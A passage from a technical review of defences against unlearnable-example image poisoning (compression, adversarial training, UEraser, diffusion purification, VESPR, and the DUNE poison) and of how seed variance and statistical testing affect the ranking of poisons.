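Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the usual test is a *static game*, in which the owner poisons the data once and the learner trains once. In their *dynamic game*, the learner keeps the photos it collects and can retrain on them whenever a better encoder appears, while the owner can change only future uploads. Faces change slowly, so old photos stay useful for years. A poison that works against today's pretrained encoders therefore may not work against later ones. Researchers can test whether it does by crafting a poison only with encoders available before some date and evaluating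 it on encoders released afterwards.

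## Testing defences against poisoned data

A full test of a defence needs accuracy on clean test data in four cases: training on clean data and training on poisoned data, each with and without the defence.

### Recovery and the cost of a defence

*Recovery* is the share of the lost accuracy that a defence restores:

$$R=\frac{a_{\text{defended}}-a_{\text{poisoned}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{poisoned}}}$$

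Here $a_{\text{defended}}$ is accuracy after training on poisoned data with the defence, and the other two accuracies are measured without the defence. For example, a supervised network reaches 18.9% accuracy when trained on AUE, the augmented error-minimising poison of Wang and colleagues, and 95.5% when trained on clean images. If compressing the poisoned training images with JPEG raises accuracy to 84.9%, recovery is 66.0/76.6, or 0.86.

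The 10.6 points may be missing because some of the poison survives compression or because compression removes detail that the network needs. The remaining score, accuracy on clean data with the defence, distinguishes between these causes. Zhu and colleagues measured it for several defences on CIFAR-10. Compression raised accuracy on error-minimising poison from 24.17% to 82.78%, a recovery of 0.83, while compressed clean images gave 82.71%. Compression therefore removed the poison's whole effect, and the 11.7 points still missing were lost to compression itself. A learner who compresses images that turn out to be clean loses about the same amount of accuracy.

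The table shows more of their results. They derived their own poison, MI-UE, from their mutual-information account. It makes the features of poisoned images in the same class as similar as possible.

| Defence | Clean | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Transferable unlearnable examples | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 24.17% | 22.94% | 11.25% | 9.95% |
| CutMix | 96.43% | 24.08% | 24.44% | 10.95% | 10.17% |
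| UEraser | 93.28% | 91.41% | 69.63% | 92.60% | 67.14% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82% | 71.70% | 29.61% | 85.28% | 19.29% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.10% | 84.57% | 85.99% | 84.10% | 70.56% |
| Compression | 82.71% | 82.78% | 82.59% | 82.61% | 81.35% |
| AVATAR (diffusion) | 89.15% | 86.62% | 86.28% | 88.72% | 86.18% |
| D-VAE (autoencoder) | 93.29% | 91.42% | 86.38% | 91.49% | 84.86% |

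### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* perturbs every training image again, in whichever direction most increases the network's loss, and trains the network on the result:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

If the learner's limit $\rho$ is at least as large as the owner's, the permitted choices include $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. The inner maximum is therefore at least the loss on the clean image, so a network that makes this maximum small must also fit the clean images. This holds even if the learner doesn't know $\delta_i$.

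Training against such perturbations is slow because finding each $\eta_i$ commonly takes ten gradient steps. It also lowers accuracy on clean data. Zhu and colleagues show how much the result depends on $\rho$.

| Training images | No defence | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
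| Robust error-minimising | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 11.25% | 91.70% | 89.29% | 86.07% | 84.10% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

A fair test of adversarial training uses several perturbation limits and reports the best result, because the limit needed depends on the poison. Robust error-minimising poison would seem to survive if tested only at 4/255, but not at 8/255. For transferable unlearnable examples, 2/255 is enough, and larger limits only reduce accuracy. This reasoning doesn't apply to one-pixel poison, because its change is far larger than any of these limits. When Qin and colleagues tested adversarial training at 8/255 against it, accuracy was 14.95%.

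### Compression

*Image shortcut squeezing* is the usual name for a set of simple compression defences. Converting an image to grey replaces each pixel's three colour values with one weighted average, commonly 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. A perturbation of (8, −8, 8) then changes the grey value by only about 1.4. Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to a few levels. With four levels (0, 85, 170 and 255), a clean red value of 200 and a poisoned value of 208 both become 170, which removes the perturbation.

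JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, using coarser rounding for the fine ones. This removes many small perturbations along with some real detail. JPEG therefore works best against poisons made of fine texture, while converting images to grey works best against those made of colour differences.

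The JPEG quality setting also affects accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tried seven settings between 6 and 30, where lower numbers mean stronger compression. Over this range, accuracy on clean images rose from 78.52% to 88.17%. Accuracy on autoregressive poison also rose, reaching 88.41% at quality 30, so stronger compression did not help. Accuracy on MI-UE peaked at 85.26% at quality 20. Many tests use quality 10, where accuracy on MI-UE was 81.93%, which makes the poison look about three points stronger than it is against a learner who tunes the setting.

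### Strong augmentation

Three common augmentations blank out part of an image (Cutout), blend two images (Mixup) or paste part of one into another (CutMix). They improve accuracy on clean data but hardly affect most poisons, because a perturbation that covers the whole image is still present in any part of it. The exception is one-pixel poison, for which CutMix raised accuracy from 14.69% to 64.72% in Qin and colleagues' tests.

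UEraser uses much stronger augmentations. Its Lite version applies a fixed set of them. Its Max version makes several augmented copies of each image and trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{k}\mathcal{L}\big(F(\pi_k(x_i+\delta_i);\theta),y_i\big)$$

If the poison still works on an augmented copy, the loss is low because the shortcut gives the right label. Taking the maximum loss therefore tends to select copies in which the augmentation has broken the shortcut. In the results above, UEraser lowers accuracy on clean data by only about a point, but the Max version has to process every copy.

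### Purification, projection and matrix completion

Diffusion-based purification uses a generative model trained to remove noise from images. The learner first adds random noise to the poisoned image $x'$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

where $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model then removes the noise step by step. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change that a limit of 8/255 permits. The noise drowns the perturbation, and the model rebuilds a plausible image without it. AVATAR is the best-known version. It suits most bounded poisons and costs about five points on clean data, but the learner needs a suitable diffusion model, which somebody must have trained on clean images. D-VAE purifies images in a similar spirit with a variational autoencoder, a network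 that squeezes an image through a narrow code and reconstructs it.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed *orthogonal projection* in 2023 to target linear shortcuts. The learner fits a linear classifier to the poisoned pixels and converts its class weights into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$. The learner then replaces each image $x'$ with $x'-QQ^\top x'$, which has no component along those vectors. On CIFAR-10, this removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions.

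Projection works well against simple class-wise patterns but fails against MI-UE, even though a linear classifier separates MI-UE's perturbations with 99.89% accuracy. Linear separability is therefore not enough for projection to succeed, probably because the perturbations still predict the class along other directions after the learner removes the first ten.

*Matrix completion* treats each colour channel as a table of numbers and deletes a random share of the entries. To fill them in, it assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that a few row and column patterns explain most of it. Broad image structure survives this process, but a fine perturbation tends not to. He et al. proposed matrix completion as a defence against their contrastive poison. The broader comparisons below do not include it, so its drawbacks relative to the other defences are unclear.

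### APBench

APBench, a 2023 benchmark by Qin and colleagues, covers nine supervised poisons, two poisons aimed at contrastive learning, eight defences and four ordinary augmentations, on four datasets. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for six of the poisons. The last two columns are calculated from the six defences shown and the benchmark's 94.32% accuracy for training on clean data without a defence.

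| Poison | None | CutMix | Grey | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training | Average recovery | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 20.78% | 22.28% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47% | 26.22% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial, targeted | 6.27% | 14.21% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
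| Hand-designed separable patterns | 13.06% | 17.69% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Autoregressive | 11.74% | 12.60% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| One-pixel | 14.69% | 64.72% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The best recovery is at least 0.80 for every poison, so each poison fails against at least one defence. The average recovery can make a poison look more protective than it is. One-pixel poison averages 0.49, but a learner who tries plain JPEG compression recovers 80% of the lost accuracy. As with learning methods, the average depends on which defences the researcher includes. Leaving out CutMix and grey conversion would raise the average for adversarial poison from 0.60 to 0.87 without changing what a learner could do.

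The best recovery matters more to a data owner because the owner commits to one poison before the learner chooses a defence. Worst-case accuracy over learners matters for the same reason. A learner who wants a single defence and doesn't know which poison the images carry needs to know each defence's lowest accuracy across poisons. Among the defences in the table, JPEG and UEraser-Max have the highest minimum, at about 78% each, and grey conversion has the lowest, at 11%.

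APBench's main tables have no results for clean training data under each defence, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy loss is caused by the defence itself. Zhu and colleagues' results on clean data suggest that, for JPEG compression, most of it is.

Defences also work less well on larger photographs and against larger perturbations. On 100 ImageNet classes, UEraser-Max raises accuracy under error-minimising poison from 2.94% to 44.07%. Clean training reaches 72.44%, so the defence recovers only 59% of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 lowers accuracy with JPEG compression from 80.72% to 55.96%, while UEraser-Max still reaches 88.09%.

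For contrastive learners, Qin and colleagues tested defences against contrastive poison and transferable unlearnable examples. They applied each defence to the images before the learner's usual augmentations, so they used UEraser-Lite instead of UEraser-Max.

| Learner | Poison | None | Grey | JPEG | UEraser-Lite | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 47.25% | 46.91% | 66.76% | 68.42% | 83.22% |
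| SimCLR | Transferable unlearnable examples | 57.10% | 56.37% | 67.54% | 66.59% | 84.24% |
| MoCo | Contrastive | 53.78% | 53.34% | 65.44% | 72.13% | 83.08% |
| MoCo | Transferable unlearnable examples | 66.73% | 64.95% | 67.28% | 74.82% | 82.48% |

Converting images to grey has no effect on poisons crafted against contrastive learners, because these learners train on grey views and the poisons are already made to work on them. JPEG compression helps much less than it does against supervised poisons. Only purification raises accuracy above 80%, so a ranking of defences from supervised tests doesn't apply to contrastive learning.

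### VESPR and the scoring of a self-supervised defence

Contrastive learning can defend against poisons that depend on labels. Styborski and colleagues tested this defence in 2024 and then tried to improve on it with a method called VESPR.

VESPR trains one encoder with two heads: a classifier, which uses labels, and a projection head, which is used for the contrastive loss. It makes two augmented views of each image, then takes ten steps to perturb one of them by up to 4/255 in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. It trains the encoder to match the perturbed view to the other view and to classify the perturbed view correctly, weighting the two losses equally. A supervised classifier trained on poisoned images relies heavily on the poison, so a perturbation that increases its loss will mostly disrupt the poison.

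The main test covered six earlier defences and seven poisons on ImageNet-100. Four of the defences appear below. The other two, Cutout and Mixup, did no better than CutMix on minimum accuracy and about the same on average accuracy.

| Training images | No defence | Adversarial training | CutMix | Compression | SimCLR | VESPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.66% | 69.76% | 81.08% | 71.58% | 70.96% | 74.84% |
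| Adversarial | 8.18% | 42.88% | 8.38% | 24.22% | 41.80% | 48.68% |
| Contrastive | 57.46% | 48.76% | 62.28% | 50.18% | 14.80% | 54.40% |
| Class-wise convolution | 6.10% | 36.34% | 5.70% | 3.58% | 26.12% | 45.20% |
| Separable patterns, 16/255 | 6.62% | 28.92% | 7.84% | 33.70% | 62.06% | 56.34% |
| One-pixel | 51.00% | 52.56% | 65.12% | 57.36% | 62.22% | 63.26% |
| Robust error-minimising | 14.18% | 57.34% | 16.10% | 67.52% | 65.30% | 70.36% |
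| Error-minimising | 6.32% | 43.26% | 5.80% | 41.18% | 50.02% | 49.34% |
| Minimum over poisons | 6.10% | 28.92% | 5.70% | 3.58% | 14.80% | 45.20% |
| Average over poisons | 21.41% | 44.29% | 24.46% | 39.68% | 46.05% | 55.37% |

VESPR raises the minimum score by 16 points over adversarial training and the average score by 9 points over SimCLR. It has the highest score on only three of the seven poisons, but a learner who could pick the best defence for each poison would average 57.7%, little more than 2 points above using VESPR every time.

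Recovery can be calculated for only four of the poisons, because Styborski and colleagues made the adversarial, contrastive and error-minimising poisons for a fifth of the images and did not train on a clean set of that size. With VESPR, recovery is 0.89 for robust error-minimising poison, 0.70 for separable patterns, 0.55 for convolution and 0.46 for one-pixel poison. One-pixel poison has the lowest recovery of the four but the second-highest accuracy, because it lowered accuracy the least to begin with.

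VESPR and SimCLR were scored differently, which complicates the comparison. According to the supplement by Styborski and colleagues, the SimCLR scores come from a linear probe trained on poisoned images, with the same number of epochs, batch size and learning-rate reductions as He and colleagues' probe. VESPR's scores come from the classifier trained together with its encoder. When Styborski and colleagues froze the VESPR encoder and trained the same probe on it with poisoned images, its average score fell to 46.40%, almost identical to SimCLR's 46.05%, and its minimum fell to 20.50%, below that of adversarial training.

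Most of the measured gain therefore comes from the classifier, not from features that a new linear layer can use. A learner can keep that classifier, so it still benefits in practice. The nearest-neighbour scores in the supplement are more favourable to the encoder. With 20 neighbours from about 10,000 poisoned images, VESPR averages 50.38% and SimCLR 36.15%. The supplement doesn't include a clean probe on both encoders, which would help settle whether VESPR learns better features or only a more robust final layer.

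Using SimCLR as the baseline also makes VESPR's gain look slightly larger. MoCo averages 49.38% on the same poisons, and VESPR's gain over it is 6 points. The supplement does not report the number of seeds, so differences as small as the 0.7 points between SimCLR and VESPR on error-minimising poison mean little.

### Two poisons from 2026

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the best defences are still hard to get past. In their tests, compression and AVATAR each brought raw accuracy above 80% for every poison, including MI-UE. Recovery was 0.81 to 0.86 for compression and 0.87 to 0.93 for AVATAR.

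Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, report a very different result for their poison, DUNE: none of seven main defences raises accuracy to 60% on CIFAR-10. DUNE adds two perturbations to each image. The first is a form of targeted adversarial poison within 8/255, crafted on five checkpoints of a ResNet-18 so that each class looks like the class three places further down the list. The second shifts the red, green and blue values across the whole image by one constant each, using the same three constants for every image in a class.

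The table sets the two papers side by side and includes error-minimising poison as a control, because both groups tested it.

| Defence | Error-minimising, Zhu and colleagues | MI-UE, Zhu and colleagues | Error-minimising, Wang, Zhang and colleagues | DUNE, Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.17% | 9.95% | 18.26% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 84.57% | 70.56% | 69.72% | 24.96% |
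| UEraser | 91.41% | 67.14% | 82.08% | 19.55% |
| Orthogonal projection | 71.70% | 19.29% | 64.37% | 12.81% |
| JPEG or similar compression | 82.78% | 81.35% | 78.91% | 28.88% |
| AVATAR | 86.62% | 86.18% | 82.15% | 26.73% |
| D-VAE | 91.42% | 84.86% | 75.44% | 39.84% |
| ECLIPSE (diffusion) | not tested | not tested | 82.07% | 57.49% |

Compression and AVATAR work about equally well on error-minimising poison in both papers, so poor implementations can't explain why they fail against DUNE. The colour shift is a better explanation. JPEG preserves the average colour of each block fairly well, and random noise averages near zero over a whole image, so it masks fine texture but not a constant shift. The colour shift and the rest of the perturbation each make the defence against the other less effective. JPEG brings accuracy to 80.65% when the colour shift is left out, about the same as for earlier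 poisons, and conversion to grey brings it to 64.44% when the colour shift is used alone.

DUNE can also change images more than MI-UE can. It adds a colour shift on top of a perturbation of up to 8/255, and three measures of image similarity penalise the shift only when the picture changes too much. One penalty starts when the typical change reaches a tenth of the colour range, or about 25/255. The other two may keep the shift smaller, but the total change can clearly exceed 8/255. APBench's results at 16/255 show that a larger perturbation alone can make JPEG compression a considerably weaker defence. A fair comparison would hold DUNE's total change to 8/255, or give MI-UE the same extra colour shift.

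Some of the defences in the DUNE comparison also look weaker than they should. With UEraser, accuracy on autoregressive poison is 45.83% in that comparison, 90.12% in APBench and 93.32% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. For robust error-minimising poison, the scores are 43.34%, 92.43% and 69.63%, in the same order. Shorter training may partly explain the gap with Zhu and colleagues, who train for 200 epochs while Wang, Zhang and colleagues train for 80, because heavy augmentation slows learning. The 19.55% accuracy reported for DUNE under UEraser is therefore probably too low.

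Results on ImageNet-100 support this doubt. UEraser, the best defence against both poisons, raises accuracy on DUNE from 6.78% to 49.22%, about four points below the 53.40% it reaches on error-minimising poison. DUNE is far stronger when judged by its average accuracy, which includes the undefended score and is 16.67%, against 31.03% for error-minimising poison.

### Defences designed for a particular poison

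Testing a poison only against general-purpose defences doesn't show how it fares against someone who has studied it. The owner's method usually becomes public, so a learner can design a defence specifically for it. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the best of six general defences against the convolution poison reaches 49.32% accuracy. COIN, which applies random matrix transformations to undo this type of poison, reaches 72.02%. COIN barely helps against error-minimising poison (19.49%), so a researcher looking for a generally useful defence would have had little reason to try it.

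A poison's designers also know the standard defences and can choose a method that avoids them. For example, robust error-minimising poison was designed to resist adversarial training, but adversarial training with a larger perturbation limit later overcame it. A high score against a fixed list of defences therefore partly reflects how well the designers knew the list.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues did test defences that use knowledge of DUNE. Adding random colour shifts and random noise to the training images kept accuracy below 30%, and replacing the noise with adversarial training helped somewhat more. Neither is a very direct response. Random shifts blur the constant colour signal, but the learner can remove it. Subtracting each channel's average from an image turns $x+c$ into

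$$(x+c)-\overline{(x+c)}=x-\bar{x}$$

for any constant $c$, apart from values that the owner had to clip at 0 or 255. The learner doesn't have to know $c$ or even the image's class.

They also tested a defence of this kind, which normalises the channels of each image and then applies JPEG. It raised accuracy on DUNE to 67.97%, while none of the seven main defences reached 60%. If clean accuracy is about 94%, that is a recovery of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for ECLIPSE. The same combination gives between 79.22% and 81.89% on six earlier poisons, so the accuracy it loses on clean data is unlikely to explain the whole gap to 94%, and some of DUNE's effect probably survives. Still, these two preprocessing steps need little compute and recovered more accuracy than either of the diffusion models. The 67.97% is the best result so far, but nobody has yet reported combining the two steps with UEraser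 or with longer training.

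## Repeated seeds and the size of a real difference

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, three poisons have worst-case accuracies of 42.8%, 43.3% and 44.0% on CIFAR-10. Whether the first poison is really the strongest depends on how much each score would vary across runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

### Four sources of variation

A contrastive test has four sources of chance variation. The first is the poison itself, because most methods start from a randomly initialised source network and many use random augmentations, so a second run of the same method produces different perturbations. The second is the encoder's training, with its random starting weights, image order and augmentations. The third is the probe's training, which a supervised test doesn't have. The fourth is the choice of test images, which are a sample of the photographs that the classifier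 might be given.

The last source is the easiest to calculate. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 43% accuracy, the binomial standard error is 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and about 0.7 on ImageNet-100's 5,000. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, resampled the data of three classification tasks and found that the binomial formula predicted the resulting variation reasonably well.

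Papers that give an error bar often include only the sampling error from the test set, so the bar can be much too small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly and found that the variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) simulated comparisons of two training methods. When results varied a lot between seeds, 95% intervals based only on resampled test images contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the intervals still ignored the variation between them.

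### Why re-running only the probe misses most of the variation

Suppose a researcher makes $a$ poisons with one method, trains $b$ encoders on each poison and fits $c$ probes to each encoder. This design is *nested*, since every probe belongs to one encoder and every encoder to one poison. On a fixed set of test images, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{ab}+\frac{\sigma_H^2}{abc}$$

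where $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations that come from making the poison, training the encoder and training the probe. Extra probes reduce only the last term. Only extra poisons reduce the first.

The papers on unlearnable data don't measure these three quantities separately, so the table uses invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 points. Each row averages three scores.

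| Design | Standard error estimated from the spread | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One poison, one encoder, three probes | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| One poison, three encoders with one probe each | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Three poisons with one encoder and one probe each | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the three scores agree almost perfectly and the error bar is about 30 times too small. The true standard error would still be at least 0.8 no matter how many encoders were trained on a single poison.

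The small value for the probe is plausible. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation below 0.01 points. The variation is this small because such a model has a single best solution. A probe whose training stops before it converges could vary more.

Bouthillier and colleagues explain the same problem through correlation. If $V$ is the variance of one score and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores that share a fixed stage, the average of $k$ scores has variance

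$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\rho V$$

As $k$ grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches $\rho V$. In their experiments, the fixed stage was the one that tuned settings such as the learning rate. When they changed only the initial weights between runs, even 100 runs gave an estimate no more precise than about two complete repeats that included the tuning.

Re-testing each trained model can similarly make up for only part of a shortage of seeds. *Memory or a Clock* (2026) compared two kinds of game-playing agent and calculated that detecting a 5-point difference in success would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per trained agent, and 36 with three.

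The number of stages to repeat with new seeds depends on the claim. An owner who has already released one set of poisoned images only needs to know how well models trained on those images perform, so retraining the encoder and probe is enough. A claim that one poisoning method is stronger than another also requires generating new poisons.

### How much trained networks vary

Jordan trained a small ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. The table also includes other results, among them an ImageNet study by Picard that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites. The 2026 paper itself measures certified robustness, which is whether a network's predictions provably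 stay the same under small changes to the input.

| What varied between runs | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of a fine-tuned language model, BERT-Base | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of a larger version, BERT-Large | 1,000 | 2.24 |
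| Certified robustness | 10 | 28.8 |

Longer training reduces the variation only up to a point. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found similar variation on CIFAR-10 across training lengths from 50 to 2,000 epochs.

Most of the 0.15-point variation between runs comes from the particular choice of test images. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points, because the trained networks are about equally good but make different mistakes. He found larger variation when training is unstable or when the test images differ systematically from the training images. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same classes.

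Poisoned data creates this kind of mismatch because the training images carry perturbations that the clean test images lack. Scores on poisoned data therefore probably vary by more than 0.15 points, though none of these studies measured that variation.

The unexplained 58.6% worst case for AUE in Wang and colleagues' results may indicate how much scores vary between runs. If it is the average of the highest score in each of three runs, MoCo (57.0% on average) must have beaten BYOL (58.2%) at least once. In the least variable set of results that fits, BYOL is 1.2 points behind MoCo in one run and 2.4 points ahead in the other two. The difference between the learners then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or about 1.5 points for each learner if their scores vary equally and independently. This is weak evidence, because an error in the table could also explain the 58.6%.

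### What researchers repeat and report

Wang and colleagues generate their own poisons for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then average three evaluations with random seeds. They don't describe making each poison more than once, so the average doesn't measure how much results vary from one generated poison to another. They also don't say whether each evaluation trains a new encoder or only a new probe. Regenerating a poison may change the results, since they call untargeted adversarial poisoning unstable and make their untargeted version only for CIFAR-10 for that reason.

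Newer papers are not consistently better at reporting repeated runs. *When Priors Backfire* averages five runs with different seeds, while *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports accuracies to two decimal places but not the number of runs. For comparison, *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), which is not about poisoning, repeats an image-recognition experiment with three seeds and calculates intervals for the differences.

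| Paper | Runs | Spread | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 3, for their own poisons | Not given | Evaluation seed |
| *When Priors Backfire*, 2026 | 5 | Not given | Seed, possibly without new poisons |
| *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, 2026 | 3 | Standard deviations and 95% intervals | Training seed |
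| *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, 2026 | 10 | Standard deviation and range | Model seed |

Many of the main findings don't depend on these details. On an ImageNet-pretrained network, the poison from *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* beats the next best by 14 points, a gap that seed variation is unlikely to produce. But for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the paper's three lowest scores are 11.83%, 12.06% and 12.34%. Sampling error alone is about 0.3 points, so their order means little.

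*When Priors Backfire* draws a stronger conclusion from small differences. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the data is poisoned with BAIT, the paper's own method, accuracy is 0.07, 0.03 and 0.53 points lower, respectively, than in the clean-only control. The paper presents these as successful, if slight, reductions, but at least the first two are far too small to support that claim without a measure of spread.

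### Ranking 42.8%, 43.3% and 44.0%

For $n$ runs with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a 95% confidence interval is

$$m\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is large when $n$ is small, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the true spread. With three runs, $t$ is 4.30, so the interval is the average plus or minus about 2.5 standard deviations. With five runs, it shrinks to plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations, and with ten, to plus or minus 0.72.

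If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, three runs per poison give overlapping intervals of about 41.6% to 44.0%, 42.1% to 44.5% and 42.8% to 45.2%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. With three runs per poison and equal spreads, that interval extends 2.27 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference, or 1.1 points here. Only the 1.2-point gap between the first and last poisons is larger than this, and only slightly.

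The 42.8% is for adversarial poison crafted with several checkpoints and the 44.0% is for untargeted adversarial poison, both earlier methods. Wang and colleagues mention three evaluations only for their own poisons, here the targeted AAP at 43.3%. The other two scores may therefore come from single runs, which give no estimate of spread. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing single runs falsely indicated an improvement about 10% of the time and missed a real one about 75% of the time.

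To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per poison. The table rounds up. It treats the published gaps as the true ones, and the formula gives slightly too few runs when $n$ is small.

| Standard deviation between runs | Interval from three runs | Runs for 42.8% vs. 43.3% | Runs for 43.3% vs. 44.0% | Runs for 42.8% vs. 44.0% |
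|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | ±1.2 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 1.0 points | ±2.5 | 63 | 33 | 11 |
| 1.5 points | ±3.7 | 142 | 73 | 25 |

Ranking all three poisons involves three comparisons, which calls for a stricter significance level and about a third more runs.

The researcher must also estimate $s$ first. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. A smaller pilot can give a nearly useless estimate. Knopov and Shvai examined a comparison with two runs per method and calculated that it needed about 12 per method to show that the methods were practically equal. But they estimated the spread from only those four runs, so the 95% interval for the number needed stretched from 4 to 3,542. They recommend planning with a cautiously high estimate of the variance.

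Each run in this calculation should be a complete repeat, with a new poison, encoder and probe. Making a new AAP poison adds little computing time, since it takes 2.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 32 to 40 card-hours to train an encoder like He and colleagues'. All three worst cases come from BYOL, so a researcher could start there. Training sixteen BYOL encoders would take roughly 500 to 650 card-hours per poison.

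Even with unlimited runs, researchers would be comparing the poisons only on these 10,000 test images. Some images may be easier to classify under one poison and others under the other, and more seeds don't average that out. Suppose the difference between the two poisons in an image's chance of correct classification has a standard deviation of 30 points across images. The accuracy gap then has a sampling error of 0.3 points, so the 95% interval for a 0.5-point gap includes zero. Researchers could calculate this error properly if they saved the predictions for each image.

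Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two poisons are equally strong. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, two versions of a method differ by 0.1 points over three seeds, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.62 to 0.82, and the paper rightly doesn't call them equivalent. Knopov and Shvai require a researcher who claims equivalence to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole 90% interval lies within it.

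### Taking the highest of several noisy scores

Worst-case accuracy is the highest score among several learning methods, so noise in the scores tends to make it too high. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 40% on some poison, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the five scores will average about 41.2%, because it comes from whichever method's score was raised most by chance.

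Averaging three runs of each method before taking the maximum lowers the expected result from 41.2% to 40.7%, and more runs bring it closer to 40%. Taking the maximum within each run and then averaging keeps it at 41.2%, however many runs there are.

This bias also differs between poisons. For the several-checkpoint adversarial poison, BYOL scores 42.8% and the next method 37.3%, so chance rarely changes which method is highest. For targeted AAP, BYOL scores 43.3% and SimSiam 42.1%. If those were the true accuracies, taking the maximum within each run would add about 0.2 points on average if the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, and about 0.4 points if it were 1.5. Much of the 0.5-point gap between the two poisons could therefore come from this bias. A researcher can avoid it by using one set of runs to find the highest-scoring method and a fresh set to measure that method's accuracy.

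Minimum scores have the opposite bias and tend to be too low. Styborski and colleagues rank defences partly by their lowest accuracy over seven poisons. On ImageNet-100, the versions of their VESPR defence built on MoCo, SimCLR and SimSiam have minimum scores of 44.88%, 45.20% and 45.94%. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, and the paper reports no spread between runs, so these figures aren't enough to rank the three versions.

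### Choosing checkpoints and settings on the test images

Reporting the highest test accuracy from several checkpoints or learning rates is also taking a maximum. Only part of the best result's lead is real, because some of it comes from luck on the test images.

Jordan tested whether a lead that comes from the random seed carries over to new test images. He split CIFAR-10's test images into two halves and selected the quarter of his 64-epoch networks that did best on the first half. Those networks beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second half. From the spread he reports, their average lead on the first half was probably about 0.27 points, so nearly all of that lead was luck.

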